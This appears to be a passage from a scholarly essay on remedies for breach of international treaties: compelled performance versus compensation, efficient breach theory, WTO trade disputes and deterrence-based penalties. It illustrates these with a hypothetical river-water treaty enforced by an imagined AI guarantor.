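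### Objections to compulsion when it costs nothing

Lawyers have four main objections to compelled performance. Courts have to supervise it, it coerces people, it lets the injured party charge an extortionate price for release, and it can make someone do work that costs more than it is worth. An order to run a shop at a loss could raise all four. Friedmann discusses an English case of this kind, *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll*, in which the House of Lords reversed an order of specific performance over a closed supermarket. An AI that could compel performance without any burden on itself would remove some of these difficulties.

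An AI guarantor would help most with supervising compelled performance. In Ulen's example, an actor breaks a contract to play Hamlet. If a court ordered him to perform, it would have to check that he didn't take revenge by acting badly, but it could hardly specify every gesture and tone of voice. A guarantor could watch every performance at no cost, but it would still need a standard for what counts as a good Hamlet. Some treaty duties are easy to judge, since a gauge can show how much water has passed through a gate. A duty to "cooperate in good faith" on AI safety is much harder. A state could send its weakest researchers to every meeting and answer every question slowly, and better monitoring wouldn't settle whether that was a breach.

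Ulen also points out that an order to perform often ends in a payment instead. The theatre owner might well prefer money to a Hamlet played by an unwilling actor. The actor's ability to perform badly then mostly strengthens his bargaining position. A state whose cooperation is hard to measure would have the same advantage.

The objection that compelled performance is coercive concerns the party being compelled, so it doesn't depend on how much compulsion burdens the enforcer. Dagan and Heller (2023), in *Specific Performance*, defend damages as the ordinary remedy out of respect for the autonomy of "the promisor's future self". They use the same principle to explain why courts often order performance for unique goods but don't force people to provide personal services.

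This objection applies only partly to states. Software that opens A's gates doesn't make any particular person do anything, although A's farmers lose their water. But if A has promised to send troops to defend B, compelling performance means making soldiers fight. The objection would matter more if an AI could do this easily. A guarantor could avoid much of the problem by compelling performance only where it can do so with equipment or money, and requiring compensation for the rest.

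Free compulsion makes the problem of extortionate prices worse. Economists call this kind of pressure hold-up. *Economic Analysis of Contract Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of a custom-made desk that costs $700 to build and is worth $1,000 to the buyer. Without an enforceable contract, the buyer can wait until the desk is finished and then refuse to pay more than, say, $500, since nobody else wants it. The maker foresees this and never builds it. Enforcement solves that problem, but if the enforcer always compels performance, A can be in the desk maker's position, because B can demand nearly 150 to let it keep the water.

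B can demand less for a release when the enforcer is unreliable. Suppose A thinks an order to open the gates has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. Defying the order would then cost A 90 on average, so A would pay no more than that for a release. B's claim is worth 60 on average, so B might accept a payment between 60 and 90. With a guarantor that always succeeds, the range rises to between 100 and 150. Ulen responds to worries about excessive payments by arguing that later parties will see the danger and write limits into their contracts. That may work for treaties that states sign after the guarantor exists, but it would not help with older ones.

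The objection about waste also still applies, because cheap enforcement reduces the cost of opening the gates but not the 150 that A loses when the water leaves.

### The drought year

In a drought, keeping the water is worth 150 to A, and its release is worth 100 to B. Under compensation, A keeps the water and pays B 100. A ends up 50 better off than if it had released the water, and B is no worse off.

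Under compelled performance, A has to pay B for a release if it wants to keep the water. B will accept anything over 100, and A will pay anything under 150. If they settle on 125, each gains 25 and the water stays in A, just as it would under compensation. If they fail to agree, the guarantor opens the gates, and A loses 150 while B gains 100, a net loss of 50.

The payment need not be cash. *Efficient Breach of International Law* (Posner and Sykes, 2011) suggests that when states compensate each other for joining an agreement, they probably do so more often through concessions on other issues than with money. A might offer B cheaper electricity or better access to its ports. Including other issues gives the negotiators more to trade, but the talks could then take too long to save the crops. B's government might refuse even a generous offer because its voters would resent selling the nation's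 water to a neighbour.

The division of the 50 matters less if the parties expect droughts when they sign. With one drought in ten years and a release price of 125, B's right to refuse a release brings it 2.5 a year more than compensation would. A can offset this by charging B 2.5 a year more for the treaty. Wasted water, however, is a loss that changing the treaty's price can't recover. If neither state foresaw the drought, the treaty's price won't reflect B's bargaining power, and the choice of remedy will shift wealth between them.

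### Bargaining when B's value is private

So far, everyone has known that the water is worth 100 to B. Suppose instead that it is worth either 100 or 140, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A still saves 150 by keeping it, so releasing A from its obligation is worthwhile in both cases.

Suppose A makes a single offer, which B can accept or refuse. If A offers slightly more than 140, B always accepts and A gains about 10. If A offers slightly more than 100, B accepts only when its value is 100, so A gains about 50 half the time, or 25 on average. A therefore does better with the lower offer. But B refuses that offer half the time, and the guarantor then opens the gates, even though both states could have gained from a deal.

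B can't solve this by claiming a value of 140, because it would claim the same if its value were 100. The damage is fairly small in this example, since each failed deal would have created a gain of only 10, making the average loss 5 per drought.

The result also depends on who makes the offer. If B knows that A saves 150, B can demand slightly less than 150, and A will accept. The guarantor could ensure that every worthwhile deal goes through by letting B name the price, though B would then take nearly all the gain.

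That solution fails when A's saving is private as well. Suppose it is either 110 or 150, again with equal probability and independently of B's value. A deal is worthwhile unless A saves 110 and B's value is 140. No bargaining procedure can produce all the worthwhile deals, and only those, without outside money:

1. When A saves 110, it gets a release only if B's value is 100, which is half the time. It will pay at most 110 for each release, or 55 on average.
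2. When A saves 150, it could pretend to save only 110. It would then get a release half the time for 110, which is an average gain of 20. To make honesty worthwhile, the procedure must leave it at least 20, so it can't charge A more than 130.
3. A's payments therefore average at most (55 + 130) / 2 = 92.5.
4. When B's value is 140, it grants a release half the time and needs at least 140 for each, or 70 on average.
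5. When B's value is 100, it could pretend that it was 140 and gain 40 half the time, or 20 on average. It must therefore receive at least 120 to be honest.
6. B must receive an average of at least (70 + 120) / 2 = 95, which is 2.5 more than A can be made to pay.

In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal between a buyer and a seller happens, unless someone subsidises it or one of the parties has to take part against its interests. The result applies when the two parties' values are private and each spread continuously over a range, and neither party can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile.

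The theorem covers every possible bargaining procedure, including talks between skilled AI negotiators. They could save time and avoid careless mistakes, but each would still have reason to misstate how much its side has at stake. Calabresi and Melamed make the related point that a world without transaction costs would need perfect knowledge as well as free negotiation.

A guarantor could reduce the private information, for instance by inspecting B's farm records and telling A what the water is worth. But it would then have to do much of the valuation that compelled performance was supposed to avoid. The guarantor could instead drop the requirement that B agree, as a liability rule does.

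### What the guarantor has to know

To award compensation, the guarantor has to know how much B has lost. It doesn't need to know what releasing the water would cost A, because A can compare the two figures itself and will release the water if that is cheaper than paying. To compel performance, the guarantor needs neither figure, but it has to know what counts as performance and whether performance is still possible.

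If the guarantor can't find out B's actual value, it could charge A the average of B's two possible values. The table compares the average joint gain under this rule with that under compelled performance, where A makes B one offer to be excused from releasing the water. Both gains are relative to releasing the water in every drought. A still saves 150 by keeping the water, and B's two possible values are equally likely.

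| Value of the water to B | Compelled performance | Compensation at the average value | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or 140 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 or 190 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

In the first row, compensation is set at 120, so A always pays and keeps the water. This is the right outcome, although B receives 20 too much or too little. In the second row, compensation is 140 and A again always keeps the water, even when it is worth 190 to B. Under compelled performance, A offers about 90 and B refuses whenever the water is worth 190 to it, which is when B should get the water. Compensation therefore works well when the guarantor's errors are small compared with the gain from a release. When the guarantor could be badly wrong about B's loss, B's right to refuse is useful protection.

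A valuation also needs a limit on which losses count. Ulen describes a bank that transfers money late, so that a customer can't buy tickets to an event he desperately wanted to attend. A court would generally limit the award to losses the bank could have foreseen, and would leave out the extra value he placed on going. B's losses could spread in a similar way if the crops die, food prices rise, a bank that lent to farmers fails, and voters throw out the government. The guarantor might be able to estimate from data how likely each of these was to follow from the shut gates, but it would still need a legal rule to decide which of them A must pay for.

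Compelled performance avoids these questions, but it isn't neutral between the two states. B can refuse to release A from its obligation, so it can demand part of what A would save by not performing. Under compensation, A chooses whether to perform and keeps the whole saving if it doesn't. If the treaty doesn't specify who should benefit from a drought, the guarantor's choice of remedy affects who does.

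### Restitution and the dispute over the default

The International Law Commission's Articles put restitution before compensation, unless restitution is impossible or would disproportionately burden the wrongdoer. The injured state may generally ask for compensation instead, much as Schwartz wanted buyers to be able to choose between performance and damages.

The exception for impossibility is easy to justify. Ulen imagines a resort owner who promises guests sunshine and gives them a week of rain. No court order can change last week's weather. If the guests had a right to performance anyway, they could demand any sum to give it up. Once B's crops have died, no order can restore the lost season either, so money is the only practical remedy.

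The exception for disproportionate burdens compares A's burden with what B gains from having water instead of money. If a payment of 100 would leave B as well off as the water would, B gains nothing more from restitution, and almost any burden on A looks disproportionate. So the better the guarantor becomes at working out full compensation, the less often it should order restitution that places a heavy burden on A. But if a city in B is running out of drinking water, money is a poor substitute, and A may have to bear a large burden.

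A couldn't use this exception to keep the gates shut for the rest of the summer. While the breach continues, A also has a duty to stop it, and the Commission applies the proportionality test only to repairing harm already done, not to that duty. Under the default rules, A must therefore open the gates unless the drought excuses it or B agrees to release it from the obligation.

Scholars disagree about whether such a strong default makes sense. In *Optimal Protection of International Law* (2008), Joost Pauwelyn argued that a property rule should be the default, so that no state could acquire another's legal entitlement without its consent. Posner and Sykes take the opposite view. They think a state in breach should bear the costs that it imposes on other states but no further punishment, and they interpret some of the vaguer provisions in the Articles in line with this. (Part of the dispute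 is about whether it is acceptable to breach and pay at all, which is a separate question from how well each remedy works.)

Calabresi and Melamed's reasoning gives some support to both sides. A property rule suits A and B fairly well, because they are only two states, they negotiate with each other all the time, and an outsider would struggle to value a summer's water. It would suit a trade agreement with 100 members much less well, because a state that wanted to depart from one rule might have to buy the consent of all the others. Trade losses are also easier to estimate, using prices and sales. The best default for a guarantor is probably compelled performance where obligations are between a few states and losses are hard to value, and compensation where there are many parties and good data on losses.

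### Security and territory

Some losses are so hard to value that any official price would be arbitrary. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of people distressed to see others sell themselves into slavery. There is no acceptable way to measure that distress, so courts can't use a liability rule to charge the buyer for it, and lawmakers have to either ignore the harm or forbid the sale.

If a guarantor accepted the market value of the farms, houses and mines in a border province as full payment for it, any rich state could take the province whether or not the people there wanted to leave. A property rule would still allow voluntary transfers, as when Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867.

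Compensation would also be hard to set if territory were taken piece by piece. Suppose A takes one hill at a time along B's border and pays for each. Losing the first hill may do B little harm because it can still defend the others, but losing the last could leave its capital exposed. To price the first hill, the guarantor would have to predict whether A meant to take the rest. Compelled return avoids the need for this prediction, provided the guarantor acts before A has gained a decisive military advantage.

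Security commitments raise another problem because the states most willing to pay may be the ones that do the most harm. Suppose a treaty lets inspectors visit military sites, but a state can refuse a visit if it compensates the others. Nine states in ten have nothing to hide, and a refusal by one of them costs the others 10, mainly in extra surveillance. The tenth is building a forbidden weapon, and its refusal costs them 1,000. The guarantor sets the price at the average loss, which is 109.

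An honest state would save only 20 by avoiding the visit, so it lets the inspectors in, while the state with the weapon pays 109 to keep them out. The other states receive about a ninth of what they have lost. A higher price might deter the violator, but ordering the inspection is much simpler, because the guarantor could calculate the right price only if it already knew what was inside the building.

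Even a property rule may be too weak for some security commitments. A could offer B a large sum to allow missiles in a demilitarised zone between them, and B might accept. If the missiles could also reach C, a state that isn't party to the treaty, the sale would harm C without its consent. Calabresi and Melamed justify some bans on sales by this kind of harm to third parties, using the example of a landowner whose sale to a polluter lowers the value of the neighbours' land. A guarantor that enforced only what A and B had agreed would have no ground for blocking the sale unless they had given C a right to object.

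## Whether to tolerate efficient breach

If A keeps the water in a drought and pays B 100, the breach is efficient, because A saves more than B loses. The treaty may have allowed A to pay instead of releasing the water. But A may have had no right to make that choice, in which case it did wrong and the money only repairs the damage. The guarantor has to decide which is true, so that it knows whether to drop the matter once A has paid or keep pressing A to open the gates.

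### The argument, premise by premise

In *Efficient Breach*, Klass (2014) calls the theory the most widely known and widely criticised economic claim about contract law. Its supporters often cite the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1897 that the duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you will pay damages if you break it. Holmes acknowledged that this view "stinks in the nostrils" of those who want as much ethics in the law as they can get.

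Holmes was describing the law, and economists added the claim about efficiency in the 1970s. Morrison's *Efficient Breach of International Agreements* (1994) gives an example. A manufacturer agrees to sell a machine for $100. It costs $80 to make, and the buyer would earn $110 from it. Then a second buyer offers $130. If the manufacturer sells to the second buyer and pays the first buyer the $10 of lost profit, it makes $40 instead of $20, and the first buyer loses nothing.

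Posner and Sykes apply the same reasoning to states. Their argument has five premises:

1. A treaty has no moral force just because it is law. States should keep it when doing so makes them, or the world, better off.
2. No treaty covers every contingency, so performance will sometimes cost one state more than it is worth to the others.
3. Governments mostly ignore the harm they do to foreigners, so without a remedy they would breach too often.
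4. A state that must pay for the harm will breach only if it gains more than the others lose.
5. A higher charge would also stop some breaches that are worth having.

They conclude that a state in breach should pay for the harm it does and no more. They prefer this to making the state buy the other members' permission, because members of a large treaty can withhold consent to get a higher price.

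Posner and Sykes judge whether states are "better off" by total gains. One rule is more efficient than another if some states gain more from it than others lose, even if the losers get no compensation. By that test, it would be efficient for A to keep the water and pay B nothing, since A saves 150 and B loses 100. They add that no state will join a treaty unless it expects to benefit overall. This protects B when it decides whether to sign, but B could still bear an uncompensated loss in a particular drought.

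Whether a breach is efficient also depends on whose gains count. For trade, Posner and Sykes measure the political gains and losses of governments, which may differ from the welfare of their citizens. A tariff that costs shoppers a great deal could count as efficient if it won ministers enough support from one industry. A guarantor that adopted this standard would serve officials, and it would need a reason to prefer them to the public.

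A well-informed guarantor creates another difficulty for the theory. Posner and Sykes want violators to pay because other states usually can't see how much a breach is worth to the state that commits it. They accept that if other states could easily tell efficient breaches from inefficient ones, those states could leave the efficient ones alone and retaliate only against the rest. A guarantor that knows A would gain 150 and B would lose 100 could do the same, leaving B uncompensated. But if B couldn't count on either water or money, it might plant fewer crops or build a costly reservoir of its own. Preventing this is an efficiency reason for compensating B. Apart from that, B's claim to the 100 has to rest on A's promise.

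### Losses, payment and third parties

Suppose that losing the water deprives B's farmers of 100 and its government of political support worth another 80. A pays 100, keeps the water and considers the breach a success, although the two governments together are 30 worse off. Brewster raises this problem in *Posner and Sykes Book Symposium*. Whether a breach is efficient depends on political gains and losses, but a tribunal can generally compensate only for losses it can observe, such as money. She thinks bargaining may work better between two states, because each knows its own politics. An AI might estimate crop losses very accurately and still have a poor idea of how much a humiliation has hurt a government. The government would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate the harm.

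Whether a breach is efficient also depends on the cost of collecting the payment. A transfer of 100 from A to B wastes nothing in itself, but retaliation does. If B answers the breach with tariffs, its own consumers pay more, and a small country may hurt itself more than it hurts A. If the retaliation destroyed 60 worth of trade, it would wipe out the gain of 50 from keeping the water.

The theory of efficient breach assumes that the injured state gets paid, which usually doesn't happen at present. Morrison points out that there is little chance of anyone forcing a state to pay damages. In principle, a state could ask for payment in advance. If there is an even chance of a breach that would cost it 40, it could demand 20 when it signs. But in treaties states mostly exchange obligations, not money, and Morrison finds it hard to imagine Germany paying Russia $25 billion to cover the risk that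 Germany might break a trade agreement. An AI guarantor that could reliably collect damages would therefore make the theory much more attractive.

Reliable payment would also help to separate opportunistic breaches from those caused by a real change in circumstances. Morrison describes a country that lets a foreign company build a copper mine and then seizes it. Nothing has changed except that the company has already spent its money, and the country is tempted to take the benefit without keeping its side of the bargain. If the country had to pay the full value of the mine, it would gain little by seizing it. A state whose costs have risen sharply, like A in a drought, would still find it worthwhile to breach and pay.

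Harm to other states is harder to deal with. Suppose a subsidy is worth 150 to the state that pays it and costs ten other states 30 each. If only one of them complains, the subsidising state pays 30 and carries on, though the breach does 300 of harm in total. Brewster notes that complaints about trade often come from only a few of the states affected, partly because litigation is expensive and partly because some states are much weaker than others. A guarantor that detected every breach could add up the losses without waiting for a complaint. But it might have no authority to order compensation for affected states that never joined the treaty.

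### A promise to perform or pay

Markovits and Schwartz (2011), in *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, defend paying damages but reject the usual argument for it. They point out that if nothing hinders bargaining, the parties will reach the efficient result under any remedy. The usual argument therefore holds only if something hinders bargaining, as it did when A and B each kept their values private.

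They argue instead that the seller in most commercial contracts promises either to deliver the goods or to pay the buyer what he would have gained from them. A seller who pays has therefore kept the contract. A seller breaches only by doing neither, and they call efficient breach a myth because no breach of that kind is efficient.

Lawyers have long resisted this reading. Frederick Pollock wrote in 1881 that a man who orders a coat from his tailor wants the coat, not insurance against going without one. Klass (2012), in *To Perform or Pay Damages*, argues that Markovits and Schwartz have a model in which the double promise makes sense, but no good argument that businesses intend it. Shiffrin (2012), in *Must I Mean What You Think I Should Have Said?*, objects to reading into a promise the terms a theorist would recommend. She had argued earlier that people have a moral duty to do what they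 promise, and that contract law requires less than morality does when it lets them pay damages instead.

Markovits and Schwartz have a reasonable answer for the cases they have in mind, which involve companies trading widgets at arm's length. Offering a company money for undelivered widgets doesn't misunderstand the relationship the way offering a friend $50 for a cancelled dinner would. They also say the buyer shares the gain through a lower price, since competition forces sellers to pass on what they save by being able to pay instead of perform. In their reply to Klass and Shiffrin, Markovits and Schwartz (2012) repeated that, on their assumptions, the remedies differ only in the cost of writing and renegotiating contracts.

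The answer is weaker for states. B has only one upstream neighbour, so no competition forces A to ask for less in return. And as Morrison observes, the return for a treaty commitment is often another commitment, which is hard to adjust by a few per cent.

States can also write an option to pay into a treaty when they want one. Many investment treaties let a government take foreign property for a public purpose if it compensates the owner. Even under these treaties, tribunals have distinguished between using the option and violating its conditions. When Hungary took over two Cypriot companies' investment in Budapest airport, the tribunal found that it had not acted in the public interest. The tribunal therefore awarded the investment's value at the time of the ruling instead of the treaty's measure of compensation, which was the lower value at the time of the taking. Posner and Sykes see no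 reason for the difference, since the companies lost the same thing either way. Defenders of such awards reply that a government should not pay the same for an unlawful act as for a lawful one.

Shiffrin's objection is stronger against an AI guarantor, even for someone who doubts that states have moral duties to each other. The guarantor's mandate is to enforce what the parties agreed. If it adds "or pay 100" to A's promise to release the water, it needs evidence that A and B meant to include that option, not just that the option would have been sensible.

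The general law gives it little help in finding such evidence. Posner and Sykes think the best explanation of the Commission's Articles is that states have an implicit option to perform or pay. They rely on the rules that reparation compensates rather than punishes and that the injured state must stop retaliating once it has been paid. But under the same Articles, A still owes the water after breaking its promise and must end a continuing breach, which is hard to reconcile with an option to pay instead. Posner and Sykes concede that restitution is in tension with efficient breach, because a state that has to give back what it took may gain nothing by taking it.

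### When payment makes a breach acceptable

Posner and Sykes say it makes no substantive difference whether a state that pays has complied or broken the law. Brewster (2013) gives a reason to doubt this in *Pricing Compliance*. She argues that a formal remedy can reduce the damage a breach does to a state's reputation, because other governments may come to see payment as an acceptable alternative to compliance. Most international lawyers assume that a formal remedy adds to this damage. Brewster uses the legal scholar Robert Cooter's distinction between a sanction, which punishes an act and still condemns it, and a price, which permits the act to anyone who pays.

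Suppose that breaking a treaty is worth 80 to a state. The treaty has no formal remedy, but the state complies because other governments would trust it less after a breach, a loss it values at 100. The parties then add a payment of 50 for a breach. If the loss of trust stays the same, the state's total loss from a breach rises to 150. But if other governments think the payment settles the matter, and the loss of trust falls to 20, the total is only 70, so adding the remedy leads the state to break a treaty it would otherwise have kept.

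This isn't always bad. If the breach harms others by 50, everyone together is 30 better off. If the harm is 90, though, the payment is too low and the breach does more harm than good. Brewster thinks that governments sometimes design remedies to make breaches easier, but they can also set the payment too low by accident, when they add a modest remedy to a rule they wanted everyone to keep.

She describes two ways a remedy protects the reputation of a state in breach. It can change what others think the treaty demands, and it lets the state show goodwill by paying when nobody can force it to. A guarantor that collected payments by force would remove the chance to show goodwill, but it might strengthen the first effect. If an impartial AI announced that a payment had settled A's account in full, B would find it hard to persuade anyone that A had behaved badly.

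Posner and Sykes doubt that reputation matters much for open democracies, since foreigners can judge them by their statutes and public debates. If they are right, little is lost when breach no longer draws condemnation. Reputation would still matter for promises that the guarantor doesn't cover, where B may have only trust to rely on.

A well-known experiment suggests that fines can work this way on ordinary people. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, picked at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. The six centres dropped the fine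 at the start of the seventeenth week.

The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four other centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that parents learned from the fine how the centre would respond to lateness. Their contract gave the closing time but no consequence for missing it, so parents who came late too often had to worry that the centre might do something serious, such as expel the child. Once the fine was introduced, they inferred that the worst that could happen was a charge of 10 shekels. They tested this over three or four weeks, found that nothing else happened, and came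 late more often.

The study covered only ten centres in one part of one city, and the fine was small. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expect that a very large fine would have kept parents on time. In later survey experiments, people who read about a similar day-care centre said that a fine would make them come late less often. Surveys record only what people say they would do, so these results don't refute the field study, but they are a reason not to treat its result as a general law.

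It is also unclear whether the extra lateness was wasteful. A babysitter in Israel then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so the 10-shekel fine was close to the market price for the time. In Posner and Sykes's terms, the parents were paying a fairly realistic price to the wrong person, because the owner kept the money and the teachers who stayed late got none of it.

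The explanation about information also applies to states, even though governments differ from parents and more is at stake with a river than with a few minutes of a teacher's time. If a guarantor had a fixed response to each breach, every state would know the worst that could happen to it. This could lead to more breaches where states now comply because they are unsure how others would react.

### The World Trade Organization

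States have already tried something close to priced breach in trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty known as GATT, members could authorise retaliation against a state that broke the rules. In practice the decision had to be unanimous, so the state in breach could veto its own punishment, and the members authorised retaliation only once. States mostly retaliated on their own instead. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which succeeded GATT in 1995, set up a stronger procedure. A panel rules on the complaint, and the losing state can appeal and then gets a reasonable time to change its policy. If it doesn't, the winner can withdraw trade concessions worth about as much as the harm, and arbitrators settle the amount if the two sides disagree. (Since December 2019 the appeals body has not had enough members to hear cases, so a loser can block a ruling by appealing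 it.)

Judith Hippler Bello, an American trade lawyer, argued in 1996 that WTO rules are not binding in the usual sense. The organisation has no jail or police. In her view, a member that loses a case may choose whether to comply, offer compensation or put up with retaliation. John Jackson, a leading scholar of trade law, replied that the member must comply. Under the agreed procedure, compensation and retaliation are temporary, and neither is preferable to bringing the policy into line with the rules. The agreement also exempts a losing state from withdrawing its policy only when the policy upset another state's expectations without breaking any rule, which implies that in ordinary cases the state must withdraw it.

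Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes sided with Hippler Bello on economic grounds in 2002. They argued that the members designed the procedure to allow efficient breach, because members who wanted compliance in every case would not have limited retaliation to the harm done. Under this limit, a government that breaches still faces retaliation, but not so much that it cannot breach when it badly needs to.

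Jackson's reading fits the text better. The limit on retaliation also has another plausible explanation, since states that fear trade wars would want to restrain retaliation even if they thought every breach was wrong. But practice looks more like Hippler Bello's account. The European Union banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, lost at the WTO, and kept the ban for years while the United States and Canada retaliated. A settlement that took shape in 2009 let the EU keep the ban in return for importing more hormone-free beef. Posner and Sykes think the ban may have benefited European officials more than it harmed officials abroad, in which case breaking the rules was efficient.

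The cotton dispute comes closest to a state paying to continue a breach. Brazil complained in 2002 about American subsidies to cotton growers and won. The United States changed some of its programmes, but not enough, and in 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate. Brazil calculated that it could retaliate by a little over $800 million in 2010, and it planned to raise tariffs and suspend some protection for American patents and copyrights. The United States then agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazil's cotton industry while most of the subsidies continued. It stopped paying in 2013. In 2014 it agreed to pay a final $300 million to end the dispute, and Brazil gave up its right to retaliate.

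The United States could not just pay a set fee and continue the subsidies. It had to buy Brazil's agreement, as it would under a property rule. But the yearly payment matched the arbitrators' estimate of the harm that the main subsidies did to Brazil, as it would under a liability rule. That estimate excluded harm to anyone else. Brewster notes that the subsidies affected many cotton-producing countries, but only Brazil sued. Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali, which depend heavily on cotton and had campaigned against the subsidies, had no claim to the payments. Nobody showed that the subsidies were worth more to the United States than they cost the world's cotton growers, so although the settlement resembles efficient breach, it is poor evidence that the breach was efficient.

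WTO remedies also leave out past harm, because retaliation covers only harm done after the compliance deadline, which can be about three years after the breach began. A state could adopt a policy that gains it 60 a year and causes others to lose 100 a year, keep it for three years, and withdraw it just before the deadline. It would have gained 180, caused the others to lose 300, and faced no retaliation. A guarantor that detected breaches at once could charge the state for harm from the first day. The charge would then be much closer to the total harm, so fewer wasteful breaches would benefit the states that commit them.

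### What the guarantor would commit itself to

A guarantor that enforced the WTO agreement would have to choose between Jackson's view and Hippler Bello's. If Jackson is right, it should have kept pressing the United States to end the subsidies unless Brazil and the other members released it. If Hippler Bello is right, it should have charged the United States and let the subsidies continue. The answer depends on what states agreed, which is not easy to determine, though the agreement's text and the members' practice are both evidence.

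A guarantor that allowed paid breach would have to treat payment as settling the matter. It would have to stop B from closing its ports to A after A had paid, even if B's public thought A had cheated. It would also have to price every loss and stand by that price, even when a rich state found it trivial and a poor one could not afford it. If both were in the same drought, the rich state could pay to keep its water while the poor one had to release its own. A guarantor that judged by total gains would count this as a success whenever it had priced the losses correctly.

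If paid breach is forbidden, A can stop performing only if B agrees or the law excuses it. This is wasteful when talks fail, and the guarantor would also sometimes enforce rules that no longer suit anyone. Posner and Sykes give the example of sovereign immunity, the rule that a country's courts will not hear cases against a foreign state. As governments came to own ordinary trading companies in the twentieth century, the rule made it hard to sue those companies over broken contracts or injuries. Some countries departed from the rule by making exceptions, and others copied them until the exceptions became the law. A guarantor that had blocked the first countries would probably have delayed a change that most states came to want.

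Groups of states differ in how far they tolerate breach. Morrison found that GATT tolerated breaches when compliance was politically impossible for a government, while the European Community, which was becoming more like a federation, expected its members to keep every commitment. A guarantor has no reason to impose one attitude on both. If a treaty doesn't cover efficient breach, it is safer to assume that its members promised to perform, because that is what they wrote and what the Commission's default rules support. The case for an implied option to pay is strongest in large trade agreements, but even there the guarantor should want some sign in the treaty or in the members' conduct that they accept payment as enough.

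Refusing to pay is a separate wrong, whatever the guarantor decides about A's choice to pay instead of performing. Markovits and Schwartz have no moral objection to a penalty above the buyer's loss for a seller who neither delivers nor pays. Brewster similarly distinguishes breaking a treaty's main rules from defying its remedies. The guarantor could accept 100 from A without blaming A, and still treat hiding the money as a serious offence.

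### Treaties against catastrophe

The argument for paid breach fails when the breach could kill a great many people. Posner and Sykes themselves don't suggest that breaking the laws of war is often efficient. On nuclear proliferation, they worry that states will punish breaches too little because sanctions also hurt the states that impose them.

Suppose states ban a type of AI training because it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost 1,000,000. One state would gain 5,000 by doing it anyway. The expected harm is 10,000, so the breach is inefficient. Charging the state after the disaster would not deter it, because it could never pay and there might be nobody left to collect. The guarantor could deter it by charging 10,000 in advance, but if the guarantor underestimated the chance of disaster at 0.4 per cent, it would charge 4,000 and the state would go ahead.

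A trade arbitrator makes mistakes of this size too, but some of its awards are too high and others too low, the losses are limited, and a later payment can correct an error. A single mistake about a catastrophe could leave no chance to correct it. People in other countries would also bear the risk without having agreed to it, and no payment to their governments would compensate them if they died. So a guarantor should refuse to sell exceptions to a ban on acts that risk catastrophe, even to a state that offers more than the guarantor's best estimate of the harm.

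Money can make up for breaches of some other clauses in the same treaty, such as filing an annual report a week late or underpaying a share of the inspectors' costs. When a report is late, the guarantor would need to check that the state isn't using the delay to hide a forbidden project, because a state doing so would gladly pay a small fee for the extra week.

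## The size of penalties and proportionality

Suppose that A had no right to pay instead of releasing the water, and that the treaty sets no penalty for keeping it. To penalise A, the guarantor has to decide how large the penalty should be. (States can also agree on an amount in advance, but that raises other problems.) Even if the guarantor knows exactly what A gained and what B lost, it could reasonably choose several very different amounts.

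### The deterrence formula

Economists usually start from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated crime as a choice that people make by comparing what they expect to gain with what they expect to lose. A common rule in this tradition sets the penalty at the harm divided by the chance that the offender will have to pay. If a breach does harm of 100 and the guarantor catches one breach in four, the penalty should be 400. A state considering a breach then expects to pay 100 on average, so it has to take the whole harm into account. (The rule assumes that states care only about the average. A smaller penalty would deter a state that dreads large losses.)

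If the guarantor catches every breach, the penalty falls to 100, because there are no undetected breaches to make up for. But the formula depends on the chance that the violator pays, which may be lower than the chance that it is caught. If the guarantor detects every breach but collects only four times in five, the penalty should be 125.

Becker also thought that a society should tolerate some crime, because catching offenders is expensive. Fleury's encyclopedia entry, *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that the best amount of crime on this view is the amount that minimises society's total loss. Free and certain detection would remove this reason for tolerating breaches, but not the argument for efficient breach.

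### Harm and gain

Friedman (1981) points out that a punishment can be based on either the damage to the victim or the benefit to the criminal. If the penalty equals B's loss of 100, A releases the water in normal years, when keeping it would save A only 60, but keeps it in droughts, when keeping it saves A 150. The penalty must exceed 150 to stop A from keeping the water in droughts as well.

A behaves the same way under any penalty between 60 and 150. The guarantor therefore needs to decide whether A should keep the water in a drought more than it needs a precise figure, and it can't settle that question by improving detection. The economist George Stigler raised a similar issue in 1970 about Becker's theory, which counted the offender's gain as a benefit to society. Stigler doubted that society places any value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. The benefit to A's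 farms and towns has a much stronger claim to be counted than an arsonist's pleasure, but a state's gain from keeping the water to starve its neighbour would have no better claim than the arsonist's.

Even "harm" can mean more than one thing. *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations* asks what a cartel should pay if enforcement is free and the penalty is certain. One candidate is the net loss to society, which leaves out money that moves from customers to the cartel. This penalty would be too low for the water treaty. In a normal year, B loses 100 and A saves 60, a net loss of 40. If A had to pay only 40, it would still gain 20 by keeping the water. The penalty has to cover B's whole loss to prevent this waste.

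According to Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, which summarises Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), a sanction makes a person's costs jump as soon as they cross the line into forbidden conduct, while a price does not. In Cooter's terms, a penalty of 100 works like a price and a penalty above 150 works like a sanction. Suppose A owes 100 units of water, each worth 1 to B. If A is one unit short, it might pay a price of 1 or a sanction of 160.

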